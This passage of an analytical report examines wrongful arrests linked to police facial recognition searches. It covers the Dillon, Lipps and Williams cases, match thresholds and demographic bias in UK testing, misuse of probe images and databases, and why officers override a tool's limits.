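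This reply is correct but incomplete, and it means that the ACLU's lawyers overstate their case when they write that a pick "merely repeats" the match, which would be exactly true only if the likelihood ratio were 1. The lawyers also point out that witnesses picked the wrong person from an array in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States. But a list of wrongful arrests cannot show how often witnesses reject a lookalike, because a rejection often means there is no arrest and so no lawsuit.

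A witness's rejection of a match only helps if the police accept it. Detectives near St. Louis ran a search on a blurry image of a man who had assaulted a security guard while wearing a surgical mask and a hood. The candidate list included Christopher Gatlin, and they showed his photograph and five others to the guard, who remembered little of the attack. According to Inquest, the guard narrowed the six pictures to two, put Gatlin's aside and chose the other man. The lead detective told him to think about his attackers' hair and complexion, then to cover the tops of the photographs with his hand and imagine a hat. The guard switched to Gatlin. The detective said "OK!" and had him sign the picture.

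The guard presumably chose a filler first, so his rejection of Gatlin may have been a lucky guess. His choice still counted against the match, but the detective treated it as a problem with the witness.

Witnesses who know that the police have video and software may also be less careful, because they may assume that the culprit must be among the six. Inquest's article raises this possibility but does not measure it. It also quotes the psychologist Gary Wells, a leading researcher on eyewitnesses, as saying that a face search paired with an eyewitness identification should not be the basis for charging anyone. Detroit and Indiana already prohibit arrests on that basis.

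### From a photographed screen to an arrest warrant

A Florida lawsuit describes the role of a match at every stage of a case. Late one night in November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024, and Dillon sued in June 2026.

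The following account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so it gives Dillon's side. Some of its claims are made on "information and belief", meaning that the lawyers think they are true but cannot yet document them.

An officer allegedly photographed the restaurant's computer screen with his phone, and the police used these photos as the probe image when they could have used the video file. The man's face was turned from the camera and partly in shadow. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer she had seen several times.

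O'Connell circulated the pictures, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant allegedly did not tell him that the match was only a lead, how many other candidates the search had returned, or how they had scored.

O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers O'Connell saying he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had only passed its exit on the highway, and that skin cancer had left a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell allegedly left this conversation out of the case file.

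In January 2024, over two months after the incident, another officer showed the manager an array of six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. Seeing them together makes it easier for a witness to pick the best likeness instead of comparing each face with memory. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. The police never showed any photographs to the girl.

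The manager's statement is the best evidence the police had. She had been too busy to hear everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him by sight, which is the reason to trust her pick, since people recognise familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones. But Dillon lived 300 miles away, which a regular almost certainly would not, so if she was right that the man was a regular, there is strong reason to doubt that he was Dillon.

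The day before the array, O'Connell asked for plate-reader records on Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days on either side. This was a sensible request because the records could have supported or weakened the match. An analyst found no sighting of either vehicle in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. That should have lowered O'Connell's confidence somewhat. The ACLU's lawyers treat it as a sign that the vehicles were not there, which gives it too much weight, since plate readers can miss a car and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's.

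The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The table sorts the evidence he had by then, assuming Dillon's allegations are true.

| Evidence | Pointed towards Dillon? | Independent of the match? | In the application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "93% match" | Yes | It is the match | Yes |
| Manager's pick from the array | Yes | No | Yes |
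| Culprit was a regular; Dillon lived 300 miles away | No | Yes | No |
| No plate-reader sighting | No, weakly | Yes | No |
| Dillon's scar | No, if the footage was clear enough | Yes | No |
| Dillon's denial | Hardly either way | Yes | No |

On this account, everything in the application that pointed to Dillon came from the search, and all the independent evidence was missing. According to the application, the manager had chosen the same man whom the sergeant had identified with face recognition. A judge could easily read that as two matching identifications.

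Dillon's lawyers say both that the probe image was too poor to support a match and that his scar would have distinguished him from the culprit. If the image was that poor, it may not have shown whether the culprit had a scar. The original video, or older footage of a regular customer, might have been clear enough to show this.

The man did not order at the counter, so he had probably ordered by phone or online, and the restaurant's records might have contained his name or payment details. O'Connell allegedly never asked for those records. A single one could have been stronger evidence than all the resemblances combined, because it could have identified the actual customer.

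Dillon's lawyers allege that O'Connell left out the favourable evidence deliberately or recklessly. Confirmation bias would also explain much of the omission. An officer who trusts a 93% match and a completely certain witness may honestly believe that a plate-reader search that found nothing is meaningless and that any guilty man would deny the crime. The documents that Dillon's lawyers describe fit either explanation.

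The police have said little about the facts in public. The Jacksonville Beach department said only that it sends all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to go ahead. The sheriff of Jacksonville, who is also a defendant and whose sergeant ran the search, said that if anyone offered him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas County sheriff's office runs a face database that police across Florida use. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version dropped him. His office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat a search result alone as grounds for arrest.

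Each of these statements leaves the decisive check to somebody else. The deputy who arrested Dillon at his home did the same, telling him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". The prosecutors and the judge were the last people who could have stopped the arrest, but if Dillon's account is right, they could not tell from the application that the manager's pick depended on the match.

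## How much of the record of wrongful arrests do these biases explain?

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts Dillon among 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. Such cases are the main evidence that the biases measured in experiments cause harm in real investigations. But they are an unusual sample, because lawyers and reporters brought them to light. Most also have more than one plausible explanation.

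### Why the counts differ, and why all of them are too low

Published counts differ mostly because of their dates. The Washington Post reported eight cases in January 2025, and The New York Times (2025), in an article about a mistaken arrest in Manhattan, reported at least ten that August. The ACLU listed 15 in June 2026. The total is now at least 16, because ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, which is not among the ten states on the ACLU's list.

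The lists also depend on whom their compilers include. The ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case names 14 people who seem to be among the 15 the ACLU counts. The other is probably Jason Killinger, because the ACLU's list of states includes Nevada and none of the 14 cases comes from there. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*, reports that Killinger's arrest followed a match made by a casino. The complaint also describes Willie Allen Lynch, whom the ACLU apparently leaves out of the 15. Jacksonville police arrested Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He said the match was false but could not get enough evidence before trial to challenge it.

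Cases can take years to surface. The complaint gives the months of both the arrest and the first public report for 12 people, and for half of them the gap was at least 11 months. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably still unknown, and a rising count of known cases does not show that errors are becoming more common.

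Other wrongful arrests may never become known. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, notes that prosecutors do not have to tell defendants that software identified them, and that few police departments keep records of its use. The Legal Aid Society, which provides public defenders in New York, told The New York Times about a man whom police accused of attempted murder in 2022 and held for more than a month, until he proved he had been elsewhere. An innocent person with no alibi might plead guilty to a lesser charge, and nobody would list the case as a wrongful arrest.

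### What police records show

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* describes how Washington Post reporters looked beyond the publicised cases by asking police for their files. The reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those 40 had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people identified by the software without having any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

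The 15 departments make up 65% of the 23 with usable records, but this does not mean that 65% of arrests lacked independent evidence. A department counts towards the 15 whether it made one such arrest or dozens. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, since 35 of the 75 shared nothing. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty. The investigation is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it does not show how often the wrong person was arrested as a result.

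Some officers wrote that the software had made a "100% match" or had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit. This looks like automation bias, though an officer who wants a judge to sign a warrant also has a reason to write that way.

The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time. Police failed to check alibis in six, did not collect important evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical features in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two, as Lazzaro reports. In one case, the evidence they ignored included DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else.

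These figures cannot show how detectives usually behave, because when a detective checks an alibi and drops the suspect, there is no wrongful arrest to count. Cases also tend to become public because the suspect had an alibi that a lawyer could prove, so a list of known cases will include many alibis that police could have checked.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identification to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case and ran the photographs on suspects' fake identity cards through their own face recognition software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They shared the result with Fargo's detectives.

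The detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the person who uses a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. The software had linked the card to a photograph of Lipps from social media, and that match may have been correct, since a thief could have put a picture of Lipps on the card. If so, the police erred by assuming that the person pictured on the card was the thief.

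According to Carmenaty's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (2026), Lipps's lawsuit also alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, knew that she lived in Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota, did not fit the description of the woman on video and had no unexplained money. Heck allegedly did not disclose that the match came from the card. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Lipps differed from the woman on video in build, facial features and tattoos.

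North Dakota charged Lipps with eight felonies on 30 June 2025. On 14 July, a US Marshals task force arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Tennessee held her partly to resolve alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the facial recognition match may not account for all of that time. She then went to jail in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

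Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She had been in custody for 163 days, though many reports say six months. By then she had lost her home and her car.

Fargo's police initially said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026, Zibolski admitted mistakes and temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the first investigation "could have been more complete" but that prosecutors might refile the charges.

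Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2 December 2026), the city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case and bar her from refiling it.

### Trevis Williams

On 10 February 2025, a delivery man exposed himself to a woman who was cleaning a building in Manhattan. She had seen him there before and said he delivered for Amazon. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds.

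The New York Police Department's (NYPD) face-search unit told the detective that it had found no match in the surveillance video. A few hours later, another NYPD unit supplied one, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking the city to investigate. The match was Trevis Williams, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His photograph was in the gallery because police had arrested him a week before the crime, on a charge that was later dropped.

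The match report warned that Williams was only a possible match and that this was not enough to arrest him. Detectives put his photo in an array with photos of five other Black men who had dreadlocks and facial hair, and the woman picked him. A detective recorded that she was confident.

Police took Williams into custody on 21 April after catching him entering the subway through an exit gate. He told them he had started delivering for Amazon only on 1 April and had been working with autistic adults in Connecticut in February. When he said he was not the man in the surveillance pictures, the detective answered, "Of course you're going to say that wasn't you." The detective asked what would happen if he pulled Williams's employment records, and Williams urged him to. Police charged Williams the next day.

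Williams spent more than two days in jail, and his case was dismissed in July. His lawyers had obtained phone records that placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime. The police had never asked Amazon who was delivering to the building, though an Amazon spokeswoman said the company would have cooperated.

The department denies that it made a false arrest based on the technology. Its spokesman said that the victim's confident identification provided the grounds for the arrest, and that Williams's interview and his work for Amazon were also part of the investigation. The identification deserves some weight because she had seen the culprit several times. But an identification from a photo array built on a face search is weak corroboration, and she could not tell from photographs of faces that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

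Height was the better test of the match because face recognition does not select people by height. Witnesses misjudge height, but an error of eight inches would be large. The detectives could compare Williams with her description as soon as they met him.

### The rival explanations

Automation bias is the hardest explanation to confirm in either case. Lipps's lawsuit does not accuse Heck of using the software himself, and Fargo's mistake about which picture West Fargo had searched was a misunderstanding between two departments. Heck may still have seen a likeness between Lipps and the woman on video because he believed software had found one. In New York, an examiner chose Williams from the candidates, but Williams and the culprit both had thick beards and braids, so someone who had never seen the software's results might have made the same choice.

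Confirmation bias fits the Williams case better. The detectives had a description that contradicted the match and a suspect who invited them to check his alibi. His denial alone was weak evidence, but employment records could have shown where he worked in February. Still, the detectives' confidence may have come more from the victim than from the software. If an informant had named Williams instead, her identification of him could have led them to dismiss the same alibi.

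The trade publication Biometric Update favors a third explanation, poor detective work. It argues that police usually cause these errors and that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect. The account of Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, supports this. He told the radio station KFGO that Fargo police looked at Facebook to see whether Lipps resembled the woman on video and that "it kind of ended at that". Detectives who checked so little might have made the same mistake with an anonymous tip.

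West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody, because they did not think they had enough evidence. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo let only specially trained officers use the software and prohibited arrests based on a match alone, while Fargo had no policy or training. This rough comparison suggests that working practices affect whether a match leads to a wrongful arrest. But West Fargo was investigating a different incident, and its officers knew which picture they had searched, so rules and training may not explain the whole difference.

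However, the arrest depended on the software's error as well as on poor police work. The search supplied the wrong name, which the police failed to check, and without it Fargo's detectives would probably not have suspected a woman more than 1,200 miles away. Carelessness is also hard to separate from bias, because people who trust a machine often stop looking for other evidence, as Skitka's students did.

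Pressure to close cases is a plausible factor in these two arrests, but the published accounts contain no direct evidence of it. Neither crime was a high-profile murder. A heavy caseload could lead to the same shortcuts in minor cases, because a detective with fifty open fraud cases has little time for each.

Racial bias could enter at several points. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black. Lazzaro cites a 2019 NIST study that found some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. She also cites an ACLU argument that police arrest Black people more often for minor crimes, so mugshot galleries contain more of their faces. Williams was in the gallery because of a misdemeanour arrest. Reviewers and detectives may add their own prejudices.

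Seven of the eight wrongful arrests involved Black people, a striking proportion whose meaning depends on who the police were searching for. If half of all people arrested after a match were Black and errors were equally likely for everyone, the probability that at least seven of eight wrongful arrests would involve Black people would be about 4%. If 70% were Black, that probability would be about 26%. Nobody has published the true share. Even if errors were equally likely for everyone searched for, police could still be using the software more often against Black people.

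Taken together, the public accounts give more support to confirmation bias and poor detective work than to automation bias in the face comparison itself. That may partly reflect what leaves a trace. An unchecked alibi can appear in a lawsuit years later, but a reviewer's slight shift in judgment will not. Researchers could separate the explanations with records that police already hold or could easily start keeping:

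| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers who don't know the software's answer reject pairs that the original reviewers accepted |
| Confirmation bias | Detectives check fewer alibis after a face match than after an equally reliable lead of another kind |
| Poor detective work | The same detectives skip the same checks wherever the name came from |
| Pressure to close cases | Detectives skip more checks when their caseloads or targets rise |
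| Racial bias in algorithms | At equal image quality, searches return more high-scoring strangers for one group than for another |
| Racial bias in people | Officers pursue wrong candidates from one group more often than equally similar ones from another |

Police could easily make the first comparison by giving the images from a past wrongful arrest to a few dozen reviewers, mixed in with other pairs, without telling them which pairs the software had matched. If nearly all of them rejected the pair, a chance resemblance probably wouldn't explain why the original reviewer accepted it. Automation bias would then be more likely, though the original reviewer might have been careless or bad at comparing faces.

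### Few known errors, and an unknown number of arrests

Police have a reasonable case for these tools. The NYPD has used face recognition since 2011 and runs thousands of searches a year. The New York Times reports that these searches have led to matches in cases as serious as rape and murder. It also cites NIST's finding that leading algorithms produced a correct match in 99.9% of searches of 12 million mugshots. Sixteen known wrongful arrests nationwide is a small number compared with this much use. A ban would leave some crimes unsolved, and the ACLU's list doesn't count the harm to those victims.

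But nobody can turn 16 cases into an error rate. The rate that matters to someone whom the software has picked out is

wrongful arrest rate = (known + undiscovered wrongful arrests) / all arrests that followed a match

Only the first of these three numbers is available. The number of searches would not be a good substitute for the number of arrests, because many searches lead to no arrest. With invented figures for the other two, the rate could be almost anything:

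| | 10,000 arrests after a match | 100,000 arrests after a match |
|---|---|---|
| All wrongful arrests are known | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| One in 20 is known | 3.2% | 0.32% |

The highest of these rates is 200 times the lowest, and both are consistent with the same 16 cases. Neither critics nor police can therefore infer from the cases whether the technology leads to wrongful arrests often or rarely. The NYPD does not tally its successes and failures, so it has no count of solved crimes to compare with the errors.

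The 99.9% figure does not supply the missing numbers, because it comes from mugshots and measures how often the software finds someone who is in the gallery. Those numbers could be collected. London's police, for instance, recorded which of their live alerts were correct.

### Eyewitness error is the fair comparison

Even if the error rate of face recognition searches were known, it would need to be compared with that of the methods police use without them. Police may otherwise rely on a witness who picks a stranger from a photo array or on an informant with a grudge, and these methods also lead to wrongful arrests. If witnesses alone lead police to the wrong person more often than searches do, using searches in some of those cases could protect innocent people, even if the searches sometimes fail.

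Comparing searches with witnesses is complicated because police often use both in the same case, as they did in more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases. It is therefore more useful to compare how often police arrest the wrong person when they use both and when they use a witness alone, for similar crimes and evidence.

The number of wrongful arrests matters as well as the rate, because a search can supply a suspect when police would otherwise have had none. Suppose, hypothetically, that police investigate 1,000 robberies. They make 100 arrests without searches, five of them wrongful, or 200 with searches, ten of them wrongful. The error rate is 5% either way, but the searches lead to the arrest of another 95 robbers and another five innocent people. Someone could reasonably support or oppose that trade, but comparing only the error rates would hide it.

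Known cases could also distort this comparison, because some software errors may be easier to expose than witnesses' mistakes. A search can point to someone hundreds of miles from the crime, as happened with Lipps and Dillon, and that distance makes an alibi easier to prove. A witness is more likely to misidentify someone who lives nearby and cannot show where they were at the time of the crime.

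## What happens when users override a tool's limits?

Police in the Dillon case allegedly searched with phone photographs of a computer screen when they could have used the restaurant's original video. They overrode a limit only if they knew that such a picture was too poor for the software; if nobody had told them, they made an ordinary mistake. The search was unreliable either way. The remedy differs, though, because training can correct a mistake but does much less to stop officers from knowingly ignoring a limit.

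Most documented overrides involve an unsuitable picture, a lowered threshold, or a database that officials search for something other than its original purpose.

### A film star as the probe image

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and the NYPD's face-search unit got no useful candidates from the picture. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, found a sharp photograph of Harrelson online and searched with that instead. The unit chose a man from the new candidate list, and officers arrested him for petty theft, though the arrest does not show that he was the thief. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie, then a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, describes the case using police documents.

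The search relied on two resemblances. The detective thought that the thief looked like Harrelson, and the software found that the candidate did. It does not follow that the candidate looks like the thief. Many algorithms treat a template as a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and score two faces by the angle between their directions. If the thief and the candidate are each 45 degrees from Harrelson, they can be up to 90 degrees from each other, which means no similarity at all. (Two such directions picked at random would typically be about 60 degrees apart, so some resemblance carries over, but less than at either step.)

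Garvie also found that the unit edited probe images. In one example, staff replaced a suspect's open mouth with the closed lips of a model whose picture they had found online. In others, they filled in part of a face that the camera had missed, or merged photographs of two people.

Unlike cropping or brightening, replacing the mouth in a suspect's picture adds features that are not his. The software cannot distinguish the added mouth from the original parts of the picture, so the template describes a face that is partly the suspect's and partly the model's. If a candidate scores well because of his lips, that agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, because his lips are just as likely to resemble the model's whether or not he is the suspect. The edited picture may also look more convincing to a reviewer, although it holds no more information about the suspect than the original did. AI tools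 that sharpen a blurred face have the same problem, because they add detail typical of the faces they were trained on.

A sketch contains only what a witness remembered and an artist drew. According to Garvie, at least half a dozen US police departments allowed searches with sketches. She cites a test in which software searched 10,000 photographs and returned 200 candidates for each sketch. The list included the right person between 4.1% and 6.7% of the time. A random list of 200 would include the right person 2% of the time, so the sketches helped somewhat, but roughly 19 lists in 20 contained only wrong people.

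The NYPD replied that it treats a match only as a lead and that nobody had been arrested on a match alone. This addresses concerns about arrests but not the criticism that the lead itself was close to worthless.

British police have used unsuitable pictures too. In March 2026, journalists revealed that at least one force was searching with photofits, composite pictures made from a witness's description. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, called this reckless. A member of Parliament then asked what guidance covered such images. In her written answer, *Police* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, pointed to general standards on image quality and did not mention a ban. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors have since found forces uploading blurred probe images and ones that show several faces.

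West Yorkshire Police deliberately leave the judgment of image quality to the software. The College of Policing's *Facial recognition to identify suspects of knife enabled robbery* (2025) describes a scheme in Leeds in which the force recommends uploading every image it receives, so that investigators do not "second guess" which ones are good enough. The software rejects those below its quality standard. Detectives also follow suspects from camera to camera until they get a good picture, and in about seven months they identified eight robbers who would otherwise have escaped detection. This is reasonable if the filter works, and officers may well be worse than software at judging whether a template will be usable. But a filter that measures sharpness would not necessarily reject a clean sketch or a good photograph of the wrong man.

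### One month at a higher threshold

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the algorithm behind the Police National Database was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the photo being searched showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the difference. It reversed the decision the following month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that forces had complained about getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

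The NPCC had the authority to choose the threshold, so no officer broke a rule. Removing the limit was still an override as far as reliability is concerned, because the chiefs knew at the time why it was there.

The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned anyone, and that person may have been the wrong one. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tool lost three-quarters of its value. Two extreme cases fit the figures equally well.

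Suppose first that the probe images were good and that the higher setting found 92% of the people who were in the gallery and nobody else. Then 14 returns in 100 searches mean that about 15 of the 100 people were in the gallery. The old setting would have found all 15, and its other 41 returns would have contained only strangers. The higher setting would therefore have removed 41 false leads and missed one real lead.

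If the images were so poor that even the right person usually got a low score, all 56 returns at the old setting might have included the right person. In that case, the higher threshold would have lost 42 real leads.

The truth must lie somewhere between these cases. To find out where, the police would have to count how many of the extra candidates reviewers accepted, and how many of those turned out to be right. The forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited benefit, which is some evidence that real leads disappeared, since officers would notice losing them. But officers who judge a search by whether it returns a face would have complained in the first case too.

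The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, about 10,500 searches a month return either a face or nothing, depending on the threshold chosen.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests behind the dispute. The laboratory photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, mostly police custody pictures. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

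The next table shows the results at five thresholds. The second column covers searches for people who were in the gallery. The columns after it give the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned at least one stranger.

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned: all searches | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
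| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

On pictures like these, tightening the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 removes over 90% of the searches that return only strangers and loses fewer than two real matches in 100.

Wilding and Boffey report that the error rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from the 0.80 threshold, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. It is unreliable because the rate for white women is so close to zero that a handful of extra errors would have changed the ratio a lot. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the algorithm look fairer when judged by the ratio, even though it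 sends far more innocent Black women's pictures to reviewers.

When the software picks the wrong person, the people at risk are those in the gallery, not the thief in the probe image. The wrong candidates mostly share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore also calculated which groups would top the list if the people in the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would be about 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong top candidates. Asian men would be 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the wrong top candidates, and Black women would be 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong top candidates.

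Those shares would differ in real use. The test gallery had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, whereas the police hold many more pictures of white men, which gives white men more chances of a false match. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large, so at a given threshold a search would return more strangers from every group. The test pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Shop cameras seldom produce pictures that sharp, so the second column probably makes the tool look better than it would be in use.

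### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches and is more likely to wrongly include some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting is. If the 99% comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold police use must be around 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups become large.

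The main defence is human review. The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigator must both look at every possible match, and that police have reissued their training and guidance. The NPCC's lead for the database told DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, that the decision to return to the lower threshold was not taken lightly and was meant to protect the public from dangerous people. This argument is serious because a missed match can leave a rapist free, while a wrong candidate whom the reviewer rejects has only had a stranger look at their picture. But relying on review makes the reviewer responsible for errors that the higher threshold would have prevented.

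The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, despite regular contact. Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had received draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of them in October 2024.

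According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but wrongful arrests can take years to surface, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

The replacement algorithm was still not in general use in late 2026, although the Home Office had expected it to become operational that year. In March, Jones said police would test it in the coming months, and in November the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could roll it out "from next year". Meanwhile, forces have the older software, a 2020 version that its maker has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police in New South Wales disabled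 an even older version from the same company in February 2025 and declined to explain why, according to Information Age's *NSW Police switch off Cognitec facial recognition*.

The new algorithm will not settle the argument about thresholds either. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests reports that the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant difference between groups, but the police can later change those settings as "a matter of operational policy". They can again lower the threshold if they want more candidates than the recommended setting returns.

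The old system returns many candidates. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of an official inspection, reports that 74% of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. The 2024 figure was 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same systems.

### Searches beyond the original purpose

Even with the same software and threshold, a larger share of facial recognition matches will be false when the person is less likely to be in the database. French police who search their criminal records database after a burglary have some reason to think the burglar may be among its 9 million portraits. They have much less reason to think so about someone they photograph in the street for an identity check.

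French law punishes unauthorised use of the database with prison and a fine of up to €300,000, but the national police inspectorate found in 2023 that officers used it "very frequently" during street identity checks. The inspectors could not count the illegal searches, and a heavy penalty does little if nobody can identify them. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that officers got face matching on their phones in 2022 and that total queries rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024. Some of the additional queries were presumably lawful.

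Officials can also expand what a tool is used for without breaking any known rule. British police ran two face searches of the passport database in 2020 and 417 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge*. A minister had suggested using passport pictures to investigate theft and shoplifting, though the Home Office has since denied that police do this. In some US cities that ban face recognition, police have had forces outside the city run searches for them.

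The largest recent expansion is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration officers use to identify people in the street. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* (2025) describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adapted a system that the border agency had built for travellers entering and leaving the country. At an airport, that system can compare a passenger with the few hundred people booked on the flight, whereas Mobile Fortify searches 200 million images. Even at one false match in 500 million comparisons, about the rate of the best algorithm on mugshots, a search of that size would return 0.4 false matches on average. For a flight of 300 people, the average would be below one in a million.

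The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, says the app uses a deliberately high threshold and searches only limited immigration records. That could make false matches much rarer than this calculation suggests, but the department has not published the error rate. It also says its use of the app is lawful, but Illinois and Chicago disagree and sued in January 2026. They said at the time that the app had been used for over 100,000 scans.

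WIRED's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026) describes one such search, drawing on court testimony from Oregon. An agent photographed a handcuffed woman, who was looking down, after moving her into position. The app returned a woman named Maria, a match the agent rated "a maybe". Agents called out "Maria" to see whether the handcuffed woman would react. When she did not, they took a second picture, and the app returned somebody else. The agent testified that the app did not indicate the confidence level of a match. Asked what had justified the arrest, the agent cited the possible match, the woman's use of Spanish, and the presence of people with her who appeared to be noncitizens.

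The two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. An officer testing the match might have concluded that the app could not identify her from such pictures, but the "possible match" remained part of the case against her.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had gone further and regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which an officer could put above a birth certificate. Thompson opposes the administration's immigration policy, and the agent in Oregon did not call the match definitive. If Thompson's account is accurate, though, ICE had removed the requirement for further evidence, which is supposed to catch every other error.

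### Why people cross limits they know about

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), separates errors from violations. People make errors when they try to do the right thing but fail because of a slip of attention or a wrong belief. They commit violations when they deliberately depart from a practice meant to keep a system safe, usually without wanting any harm. An officer who does not know that a sketch is a bad probe needs to be told, but an officer who knows and searches anyway needs a reason to stop.

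Reason blames routine violations on people's tendency to take the path of least effort and on the many workplaces that rarely punish violations or reward those who follow the rules. Both apply to the beer thief case. Another search took little effort, while finding a better picture might have taken days or been impossible.

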